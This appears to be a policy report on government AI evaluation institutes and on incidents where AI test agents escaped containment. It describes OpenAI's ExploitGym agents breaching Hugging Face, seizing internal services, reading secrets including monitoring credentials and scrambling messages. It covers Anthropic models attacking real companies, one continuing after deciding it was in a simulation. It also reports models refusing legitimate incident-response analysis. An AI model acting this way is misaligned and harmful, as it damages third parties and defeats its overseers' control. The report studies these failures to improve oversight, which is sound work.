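| | CAISI (US) | AISI (UK) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to closed models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Legal power to request access |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
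| Yearly budget | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | Roughly $80 to 90 million | Part of the Commission's budget |

By October 2026 CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most of its published tests carry the old name. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also reports a government loan of $10 million spread over two years.

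CAISI works with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI and examines some of their models before release, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). But neither the companies nor other agencies have to act on its findings. The Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June, apparently a few days after CAISI had tested the technology. Transformer concluded that those tests had little influence on the decision.

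The centre has also lacked stable leadership. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026), and the head of NIST has been acting director since. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House.

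In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics quoted in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) fear that officials could mute or alter findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, but more money would not make up for altered findings.

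Transformer also reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Yet CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI appeared in July. Both models are Chinese, so the restriction may have applied only to American ones, or officials may have made exceptions. By November, the Associated Press was reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. Unpublished results can still inform officials, but they don't help small developers learn which dangers to test for. And if an institute publishes bad results only for foreign models, people will reasonably doubt that it is neutral. Working with another country's institute, as CAISI did on Kimi K3, is a partial remedy.

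AISI has far more resources than CAISI. The Associated Press puts CAISI's yearly allocation at about one-eighth of AISI's budget, which implies roughly $80 million for AISI. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, apparently counting the loan, and more than three times its staff. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This suggests that AISI finds more, though companies decide what to list and CAISI may report some flaws privately.

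AISI is not a regulator either, but it has better connections in government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. AISI works with the NCSC, which can use test results to advise British organisations.

The EU's AI Office has legal powers that the other two lack. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through the Office. It can request documents and access to a model, including source code, and can either evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act allows these evaluations only when the developer's documents are insufficient or there is a systemic risk to investigate. The Office's routine work is therefore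 closer to checking developers' reports than to AISI's testing. To challenge a report, it would need staff or contractors who could rerun the tests.

### A repair that AISI couldn't check

An institute without legal powers can find a problem and still not know whether the developer has fixed it. In April 2026, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and rated it the world's most capable model on individual cyber tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI also found a serious weakness in the model's safeguards after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its own external testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious cyber bypass they had verified. AISI could not properly test the final configuration, and OpenAI then released the model to the public.

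GPT-5.5 may still have been safe, because the repair may have worked and OpenAI also monitors requests and bans suspicious users. But the public had to rely on OpenAI's own assurance.

Capability test results usually stay valid longer than safeguard test results. If a model can break into a simulated network, it can still do so after its developer adjusts a filter, but the adjustment can make earlier tests of the filter obsolete. Developers and institutes could agree to reserve the last few days before a launch for testing the exact version the public will get. This retest could be fairly short, though failing to find a weakness in six hours is much weaker evidence than finding one. Smaller developers may need this service more than OpenAI does, because they are less likely to have their own external testers.

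### What happens when the evaluator runs out of time?

OpenAI's blueprint would eventually require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block the model, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed the deadline set by law because it lacked staff, hardware or time, the developer could release the model without penalty.

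Khan objects that this requirement would have the least force when CAISI was busiest. This could happen even at a well-staffed institute. Suppose CAISI has four teams, each of which needs four weeks to test a model, and the deadline is 30 days. The teams could test about 50 models a year. But if six developers submit models in the same week, two have to wait for a free team and can release their models before their tests are finished. A developer that expected a bad result might even choose to submit in a busy week.

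Without the deadline, an understaffed agency could hold up a harmless product for months. Khan accepts that preventing a single government censor from controlling a company's release is a legitimate aim. She proposes either funding CAISI to match its workload or giving it a limited extension when it runs late. In the example, four more weeks would be enough to test all six models. The delay would hurt a start-up with a single product most, so CAISI could use cheap automated tests to clear weaker models within days and keep its teams for the rest.

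A missed deadline is worse for an open-weight model, because the developer can't withdraw the weights if CAISI's test finds a danger after launch. A law could therefore let a closed model launch on schedule but require its developer to keep the weights private until the test is complete.

Even if CAISI finished its evaluation on time and considered the model dangerous, the developer could still release it. Bad publicity and the threat of lawsuits would restrain many companies, but, as Khan points out, neither would undo a catastrophe. Eight days after OpenAI published its blueprint, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse a release. That would give evaluators more influence, but their mistakes would also do developers more harm, so evaluators would need to be very good at their work.

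### How many evaluators does a large country need?

Stein and colleagues based their 2024 estimate of hundreds of public evaluators on staffing in other industries. They counted auditing staff at American regulators and scaled the numbers to an AI industry with $25 billion in revenue.

| Field | Public auditing staff | Scaled to a $25 billion industry |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250 to 2,000 |
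| Civil aviation | 1,800 | 600 to 900 |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | Under 30 | 250 to 400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100 to 200 |
| Ratings of financial securities | 30 | Under 30 |

The paper calls this a first, simplistic estimate, and revenue is a poor guide to the amount of testing needed. If the scaling is proportional, the nuclear figure assumes that 40 officials oversee an industry worth less than $1 billion, so a small error there would change the result by hundreds of people. Anthropic's sales alone now run at more than twice the $25 billion that the paper assumed for the whole American industry. Repeating the calculation with current revenue would give an estimate of thousands of evaluators, although the number of models that need testing has surely grown much less.

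It makes more sense to estimate staffing from the tests themselves. Stein and colleagues assume that examining one threat in one model may take up to a dozen people. Suppose a national body tests 20 models a year for four threats, and 12 people spend four weeks on each threat in each model. That comes to 3,840 weeks of work, or about 87 people working 44 weeks a year. If designing tests, rechecking safeguards and running the organisation take as many people again, the total is about 175. This estimate is also rough, but it suggests that a staff in the low hundreds is a reasonable target.

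At $20,000 per person per month, the rate assumed earlier for expert testers, 175 people would cost $42 million a year. CAISI's $10 million would pay for about 42 people if it spent nothing on computers, travel or outside contracts, and the loan would raise this to about 62. AISI's budget could cover more than 300 on the same assumptions. On this estimate, Britain's funding would cover the kind of institute that Stein and colleagues describe, but US funding would not, even though the United States has more of the leading developers.

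Some members of Congress want to change this. A House bill, H.R. 9363, would give CAISI $20 million a year, according to FedScoop, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million. A draft that he and Lori Trahan published in June would have provided $300 million over three years, or an average of $100 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). By the calculation above, $100 million a year would be enough.

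But money won't produce evaluators immediately. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Congress that people with these skills can easily earn more in the private sector. Khan expects specialists and classified computing facilities to be a bigger constraint than ordinary computing power. Many of the best candidates will come from the companies they would have to test, so an institute needs rules on conflicts of interest and on when staff can return to industry. Transformer reports that Burns was removed partly because of the White House's hostility to his former employer. Governments can't recruit from such a small pool if they also rule people out over political quarrels with their former employers.

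Governments could leave more of the work to private auditors. Companies that signed the White House Accord have promised to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked the Associated Press what role that leaves for government testing. One possible role is to test models from all the developers that haven't signed, including foreign ones that publish their weights.

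Khan thinks Congress should seriously consider having the government assess the leading laboratories itself, though she doesn't choose between public and private assessors. She argues that certified private assessors make sense when there are too many cases for officials to handle, but there are only about five such laboratories. The number of cases rises quickly if the government also tests near-frontier models from smaller developers, and she accepts that a mixture of public and private assessors may then be reasonable. Public evaluators could still do the work that private firms are badly placed to do, such as running tests that use secret data and checking models whose developers won't pay for testing.

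### Does a country with few developers need its own institute?

A country without large AI developers still has to protect its hospitals, banks and power grid from the models that others build. It can build a full institute, specialise and share results with other countries, or rely on tests from abroad.

A full institute lets a government make its own judgements. It can test how a model performs against local infrastructure without revealing the weak points to another state. It can also choose which dangers to study, and it doesn't lose its evidence when a foreign government changes its mind. But $80 million a year for an institute like AISI is a lot for a country of 5 million people, at $16 per person.

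Spending that much wouldn't guarantee access to the best models, either. AISI and CAISI see closed models before release because developers agree to it, and developers have less reason to make the effort for a small market. Export controls like the temporary American restrictions on Anthropic's models could also cut off an institute abroad, even if the developer wanted to cooperate. But every country can download open-weight models at the same time, so a small institute can test them about as thoroughly as a large one with similar skills. A country with its own evaluators would therefore get the most value from their work by starting with open models.

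Specialisation makes better use of limited money. Suppose ten countries each spend $8 million a year. Each could employ about 33 people, which isn't enough to cover every major danger well, but their combined budget would match AISI's. If they chose five dangers and assigned two institutes to each, every country would get two independent opinions on each danger. Each institute would also have expertise to offer developers and larger institutes in exchange for access.

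The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science would be a natural place to organise this. Its members, public AI institutes from several countries, have already run joint tests, including one on AI agents in 2025. In February 2026 the network published points of agreement on how to run automated evaluations. Dividing the dangers among institutes would require much more trust. A partner could lose its funding or refuse to share a finding that embarrassed one of its own country's companies, and classified details might never leave the country that discovered them. Assigning two institutes to each danger would reduce the first two problems but do little about classified details.

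Relying entirely on another state's results costs almost nothing. It can be reasonable for closed models, since a small country might not get access to them, and a model's biological abilities are much the same wherever people use it. But the results can stop coming, as they did in 2026 for any government that depended on CAISI's public reports. Foreign tests may also miss local problems, such as safeguards that work well in English but badly in a less common language. The World Internet Conference recommends that countries start by exchanging methods and testing models together, and only gradually explore recognising each other's results.

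### What the figures for 24 countries show

The conference's assessment, published in November 2026, gives some idea of how many countries have the foundations for any of these arrangements. Zeng Yi, of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the University of Cambridge, led the assessment. Contributors included people from AI developers such as Alibaba, Baidu and MiniMax. Researchers looked for public evidence of 130 facts about each country, grouped these into 22 indicators, and gave each indicator one of five grades. In the report, the top two grades count as evidence of "relatively stable arrangements".

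| Indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements (of 24) |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Taking part in international bodies and sharing evaluation methods | 14 |
| Safety research and risk modelling | 11 |
| Organising, funding and carrying out government policy | 7 |
| Sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders | 7 |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |
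| Controlling how systems are deployed | 5 |

Fewer than 40% of the countries had such arrangements for red-teaming and testing whole systems. More governments take part in international cooperation than can contribute this kind of testing, which suggests that a large network could easily have few members able to do it. The low figure for sharing risk information across borders also suggests that relying on other countries is risky.

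The indicators are a weak measure of how good a country's evaluators are. One is whether a national institute exists, so an office with three employees would count the same as AISI. Another is whether there is a dedicated budget, whatever its size. For red-teaming, the researchers accepted results from any domestic institution, and their sources included companies' own documentation. A country could therefore do well because it has a large developer, even if its government tests nothing.

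The assessment counts reports and official actions from January 2024 to August 2026, so a country can keep credit for earlier reports after its institute stops publishing. A "No" means only that the researchers found no public evidence, which puts secretive governments at a disadvantage and may leave out some classified testing. The assessment doesn't rank countries or give them overall scores. It also warns against extending the findings to countries outside the sample, which includes only three lower-middle- or low-income countries.

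For most countries with few developers, the best choice is probably a small team that specialises in one subject and also uses foreign results. A team of ten would cost about $2.4 million a year on the assumptions above. They could read AISI's reports critically, repeat some tests on open-weight models in the local language, and become good enough at their subject that other institutes wanted their help. If a foreign developer or institute sent a warning, the government could also call someone on the team who understood the model.

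## Who responds when an incident crosses company lines?

When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face issued the first public warning, without yet knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI had seen alerts about its agents since June but didn't connect those alerts with the breach until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. For several days, neither company knew that it had evidence the other needed.

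The agents were AI models working through ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents' search for the test's answers led them to Hugging Face. The timeline below draws mainly on OpenAI's August technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
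|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | Traces a security alert to ExploitGym agents and lets the test continue |
| 5–7 July | | Finds that agents have taken over an internal service, rebuilds it and resumes cyber tests |
| 11–13 July | Suffers the intrusion and cuts off network access on the 13th | Doesn't know that its agents are attacking Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it | |
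| 17 July | | Asks, as a customer, whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | | Gets a new alert and begins to stop the tests |
| 20 July | Compares evidence with OpenAI | Realises that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | | Tells the public |
| 27–28 July | Publishes a detailed timeline | Adds some details to its first statement |
| 26 August | | Publishes its technical report |

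### Alerts that didn't stop the test

OpenAI had at least three chances to recognise the problem before its agents reached Hugging Face. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and getting onto the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The people who led the July response didn't know how significant this was. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

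In early July, the agents overloaded an internal service until it failed. Responders then found that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet early the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. The June alert was easy to dismiss because a cyber test is supposed to produce behaviour that looks like an attack. The July decision is harder to excuse, since responders had proof that agents had taken over a system that was not part of their task.

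OpenAI had monitoring tools, people on call and a written plan for AI safety incidents, so a lack of resources doesn't explain why one team's observations in May didn't reach the right people in July. A company of fifty people might pass on such news more easily, but it might also have no tool to raise the alert.

OpenAI has since begun adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its plan. It is defining which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may pause a test, isolate a system, notify others and approve a restart. The authority to approve a restart may matter most, given what happened after 7 July.

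### Detection and containment at Hugging Face

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and a combination of several alerts revealed the intrusion. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's later report by the consultancy noze, reports that several tools had produced alerts during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or combined them in time, so the company could have noticed sooner.

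About two thirds of the actions that Hugging Face later recovered took place on Saturday 11 and Sunday 12 July, which didn't help the response. The company has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. To do the same, a smaller company would need enough people to answer alerts every day.

Hugging Face's security team cut off network access on Monday 13 July. The company then fixed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, a security training institute, reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it couldn't distinguish the test code that agents had left behind from real malware. The clean-up was large even though the agents had reached only five customer datasets, which seemed to be linked to the tests.

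Hugging Face could block the agents from its own systems but could not shut them down. They kept running on OpenAI's machines and spent the next six days attacking OpenAI's internal networks.

### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer, to find out whether its own data were safe. On 19 July at 12:03 UTC, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in the research environment, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool.

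While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored with an outside service. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel these credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account in its own investigation. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) calls this conversation his favourite detail of the story.

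The two companies might have made the connection on 17 July if they had compared technical traces that day. This depends on what Hugging Face had found by then, which neither company has made clear. Making the connection three days earlier would have mattered, because agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters on 19 July.

Stopping the models completely took longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, but on 29 July it found another version still running. A company that keeps many versions of a model needs a list of where they all are before it has to switch them off.

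### Who investigated, and who published

Both companies brought in outside help. Hugging Face hired forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI worked with its lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike, and asked two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved.

Each company could see only part of the incident. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying it recovered the agents' actions from logs on a sandbox they had used and matched them with records from its own platform. OpenAI had the models' written reasoning and the records of its research network. The agents had also used four accounts on four outside services, and OpenAI said it would notify the owners of these services directly.

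The public learned about the incident in stages. Hugging Face published its first account three days after it cut off the agents, and OpenAI admitted its part the day after it made the connection. Both companies were quick, but Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, points out that OpenAI named the JFrog software involved only on 28 July, and that Hugging Face had not named it in its report. Hugging Face also had to clarify that the cloud company Modal had not been hacked, and that the agents had got into an application one of Modal's customers ran there. Other users of the JFrog software or of similar applications would have wanted these details as soon as possible.

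The outside investigation had a narrow scope. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that two people from METR and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July.

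This period covers most of the agents' attack on Hugging Face but leaves out OpenAI's response to the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, and everything OpenAI did from 19 July onwards. The dates may have suited the investigators' purpose, which was to understand the models' behaviour. But the public still relies mainly on OpenAI's own account to learn who ignored which alert.

### Models that refused to help

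Hugging Face first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, which required its staff to submit large amounts of real attack code. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Hugging Face didn't name the models in its first disclosure, but its later report identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work, as Forlini recounts.

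The team switched to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own machines. The model helped reconstruct the timeline, identify which credentials the agents had touched and separate real damage from false trails. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. The model also helped decode messages that the agents had scrambled. According to noze, a simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets.

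GLM-5.2 was a few months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, but for this job it mattered more that the model would process the evidence. Z.ai had in effect supplied an emergency tool to a company under attack by a much larger developer's models.

The incident soon prompted an argument about regulation. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the safeguards had "impaired defensive security". Hugging Face also has an interest in the story, because it earns money from hosting open models. But the company wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and its complaint isn't unusual. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told SC Media that he still used an older Anthropic model because newer ones increasingly blocked legitimate analysis.

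### Would vetted access have been enough?

Anthropic and OpenAI already had programmes that give approved security staff a less restricted version of their models. *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a blog post from the technology services company WWT, recommends that every company that defends software get such an account before an incident. Some applicants reported being approved within one business day. On this view, Hugging Face simply hadn't prepared. OpenAI brought the company into its Trusted Access programme only after the breach.

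The objection is partly right. Applying takes little effort, and Hugging Face would probably have had fewer requests refused if it had an approved account. It also advises other companies to prepare, but by having a model they can run themselves.

Lee replies that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." Approval within one business day doesn't help with an incident on a Saturday night. WWT also lists subjects that stay blocked even for approved users, including command-and-control, the channels attackers use to direct compromised machines. Hugging Face's records were full of command-and-control material. An approved account might have let staff analyse it, but they would have needed to check that beforehand.

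The choice of model also affects who sees the evidence. Hugging Face's logs contained working credentials, and using GLM-5.2 let it keep them on its own machines. If it had used OpenAI's programme that week, it would have sent its evidence to the company whose agents had attacked it, without knowing that the agents were OpenAI's.

Many companies don't have the hardware to run a large open model. At an assumed $5 an hour each, renting eight suitable chips for a week would cost about $6,700, which most companies could afford in an emergency. They would still need to choose a trusted cloud provider, set up the model and practise with it in advance. An industry group or national body could do this once and keep the system ready for any member that came under attack. A small company should probably have both an approved account and access to such a system, since the account is almost free and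 the shared system would still work if the account didn't.

### Victims who may never notice

Hugging Face discovered the attack itself. An organisation with weaker monitoring may learn that an AI agent has been in its systems only if the developer tells it. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state's lawsuit, filed by Attorney General Rob Bonta on 16 November 2026, alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June. A government in this position needs to hear about the incident before the full investigation is finished, so that it can find out what the agents saw, whether the same weakness is still open, and whether it must inform its citizens.

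The complaint also claims that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 such incidents public, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The article cautions that the larger number doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. Some of these agents may never have left OpenAI's network, in which case nobody outside needed a warning. OpenAI said in October that it had notified the affected organisations, but it's hard to know whether it found them all without a list that someone independent can check.

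California accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. It argues that OpenAI misled people about its safety measures and knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant.

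According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI responded that the state is singling it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. The company also pointed to its detailed reports and strengthened safeguards. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens of further incidents across all major AI companies. These incidents support OpenAI's point about other laboratories and make the company less exceptional, but they also suggest that no large developer can reliably contain its agents. Smaller developers shouldn't assume that copying a large laboratory's procedures will make them safe.

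On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another agent allegedly escaped its sandbox during training and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the state's complaint says the run continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in. That would be a faster response than the five and a half hours in July, but two hours is a long time for an agent that can try thousands of actions in a day.

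### Who should lead each stage?

Several groups have proposed improvements since July. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, wrote a post-mortem with Hugging Face and several hundred security executives. METR has proposed independent investigations, and OpenAI has revised its own plan. Together with the events of July, these proposals suggest who should lead each stage, though none is a complete plan for dividing the work between companies.

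| Stage | Who should lead | What a smaller company could draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing | Every company that develops, tests or hosts models | A secure shared test site, a standby open-weight model, joint exercises |
| Detecting | The developer for its agents, the victim for its systems | Confidential warnings with technical traces of the attack |
| Containing | Whoever controls the model or system | Expert advice at short notice |
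| Investigating | Both companies, with independent investigators in serious cases | Investigators paid from a common fund |
| Reporting | The developer to victims, and both companies to a national cyber agency | A single contact that passes warnings on |
| Repairing | The owner of whatever failed | Money and staff from the developer responsible |

The Alliance recommends that companies name a human owner for each AI agent and decide in advance who can shut it down. This would have helped on 27 June only if the owner had been willing to stop the test. For dangerous tests, a better rule would be to stop a run automatically when an agent leaves its permitted area and require someone outside the testing team to approve a restart. Automatic stops will sometimes interrupt harmless runs and waste some computing time, but waiting for approval to stop a run can cause another company to lose its servers.

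A small developer should also be cautious about running such a test alone. The evaluation at OpenAI was meant to make models safer, but the attack came from it. As an invented example, suppose 20 small developers each test one model, and each test has a 2% chance of ending in an escape. The chance of at least one escape would be 33%. If they moved the tests to a shared site with better isolation and full-time monitoring, and this cut the risk per test to 0.2%, the chance would fall to 4%. Sharing a site without better containment wouldn't reduce the risk. A pooled test suite for cyber skills should therefore come with a secure place to run it.

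Detection requires information from both the victim and the developers. When a company reports an attack by unidentified agents, every developer that tests or runs agents with strong cyber skills could check its own records within a day. Searching only for Hugging Face's name would have produced many false matches, since developers use the site all the time. The victim would need to supply the accounts and server names it had found, which it might not want to publish while the attack was still going on.

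A national cyber agency could pass these details on in confidence. In Britain, the NCSC would be a natural choice, with AISI explaining what the model could do. An evaluation institute shouldn't also have to run an emergency desk, because that would require people on call around the clock and it already has few people to run its tests. Developers may be reluctant to give the government details of every failure, so the agency could treat first warnings as confidential and leave formal reporting deadlines to regulators. This contact would be even more important for attacks that use open-weight models, because there may be no developer who can shut the model down.

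METR wants AI companies to keep a systematic log of incidents and study the most serious ones in depth, to find out what in a model's training or use led to its behaviour. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it. It's a good proposal, but companies shouldn't be the only ones to decide which incidents are serious. A national body could see the whole log and pick incidents to investigate. The investigators should also choose the period they examine, so that they can look at what people did as well as what the models did.

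Cost is a smaller obstacle than one might expect. At $20,000 per person per month, three people working on site for six days cost about $17,000. Preparing the 91-page report must have taken much longer, but a common fund could cover even ten times that amount. A small developer would need that help more than OpenAI did, because it would have to find investigators during a crisis while its few engineers were busy with repairs.

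### Who should pay?

Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* reports that Hugging Face and OpenAI settled their dispute by having Hugging Face join OpenAI's Trusted Access programme. Access to a good model is useful, but it doesn't cover the cost of rebuilding a third of a company's infrastructure, and it makes the victim more dependent on the company that harmed it. The Alliance's post-mortem calls the law on autonomous systems unsettled and warns that companies with poor oversight of their agents risk liability for negligence.

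California's suit probably won't fill this gap. Penalties would go to the state. The suit also seeks the return of money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, but this doesn't obviously include what Hugging Face spent on its response. If a court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the penalties for the two named defendants would total $400,000. A court could count violations differently, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models might cost far more.

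The main economic reason to make the developer pay is that it can often prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose that pausing a test after an alert costs a developer *c*, and continuing adds a probability *p* of a breach that would cost another company *D*. If the developer would have to pay a share *s* of the damage, and has no other reason to pause, it will do so only when

*s × p × D > c*

Suppose a pause costs $200,000 and continuing adds a 5% risk of $10 million in damage. The expected damage is $500,000, so pausing is worth it for the two companies together. But a developer weighing only these amounts will continue unless it expects to pay more than 40% of the damage. Developers also worry about their reputation and their own systems, which lowers the threshold somewhat, but those concerns weren't enough to stop OpenAI's test in June.

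A court or arbitrator could reduce the developer's payment when the victim had neglected basic security. Hugging Face's own mistakes made the damage worse. According to noze, an old configuration error gave one shared account far more power than it should have had. If victims could always recover every dollar, they would have less reason to correct such errors, although they would still have to worry about ordinary criminals. If the payment were reduced by 30%, the developer in the example would still pay 70% and have good reason to pause.

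For a small victim, the speed of payment may matter as much as the amount. A start-up could go bankrupt long before a court decides how much of the damage was its own fault. Once there's good evidence that its agents were responsible, the developer should therefore pay for the emergency work: investigators, rebuilding, and staff to help the victim understand what the model did. It can argue about the final shares afterwards.

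That still leaves the period before anyone knows whose agents are involved, and attacks whose source is never found. A common fund could pay first, then reclaim the money from the responsible developer if someone identifies it. To cover one $10 million incident a year, 20 developers would need to contribute an average of $500,000 each. It would be fairest to charge more to developers that run many risky tests or deploy powerful agents, so that cautious companies don't subsidise careless ones.

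The fund would also help when a small developer causes the harm. A company with $5 million in the bank can't pay for $10 million of damage, so the threat of liability has less effect on it than on OpenAI. The small developer could be required to carry insurance before testing a dangerous model with its safeguards off, or to use an insured shared site. An insurer would probably charge more if nobody could stop the test overnight.

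## How does dual-use capability limit what can be shared?

An insured test site would protect other companies from a small developer's cyber test, but the developer would still need the test. Some tests are too dangerous to give to every developer. They measure dual-use capabilities, which can be used for both defense and attack, and a good test of these capabilities often contains something an attacker would want.

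### What makes a test hazardous

Evaluators usually have to reduce a model's safeguards to find the limit of its ability. For a closed model, that version is more dangerous than the one the public can use, so a large laboratory has good reason to give it to very few people. An open-weight developer can remove the safeguards from its own model, but it can't easily compare the result with an unrestricted closed model.

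The questions in a safety evaluation can also be hazardous. A test of whether a model can help with the hardest parts of making a biological weapon needs an answer key, which would help someone trying to make such a weapon. Even without the answers, the questions show which steps experts consider difficult. A test that contains classified facts is even harder to share.

Detailed results can also guide misuse. A malicious reader could use a table of which models succeed at which steps to choose a model to download and identify where he would still need human help. A single overall score reveals much less but is also less useful to a developer trying to fix the problem.

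Another drawback of cyber tests is that developers can train on them. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's ability to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If a national body gave its simulated networks to every developer, some would probably train on them too, and their models would get better at hacking as well as score higher.

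The tests that come closest to the real harm are the most hazardous and also the most informative. Tests of harmless laboratory skills don't carry this hazard, and anyone can use them.

### Tests that reached real companies

A test can do damage even if nobody leaks it. After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations in total.

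All three incidents involved tests from Irregular, an outside firm that builds and helps run cyber evaluations for Anthropic. The models had to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. Anthropic told them in the instructions that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did | What it did when the target seemed real |
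|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of real data | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public code library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour | Reasoned that it was still in a simulation, and continued |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |

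The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified the three incidents by 24 July. It notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it had reached by the time of its report hadn't noticed anything.

Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. That conclusion is convenient for Anthropic, which trained the models, and it fits Opus 4.7 least well, since that model carried on after recognising that the system was real. Anthropic was discussing an independent review with METR, which could check this interpretation. If the failure was mainly operational, that counts against spreading such tests more widely, because a less experienced organisation is more likely to leave a connection open.

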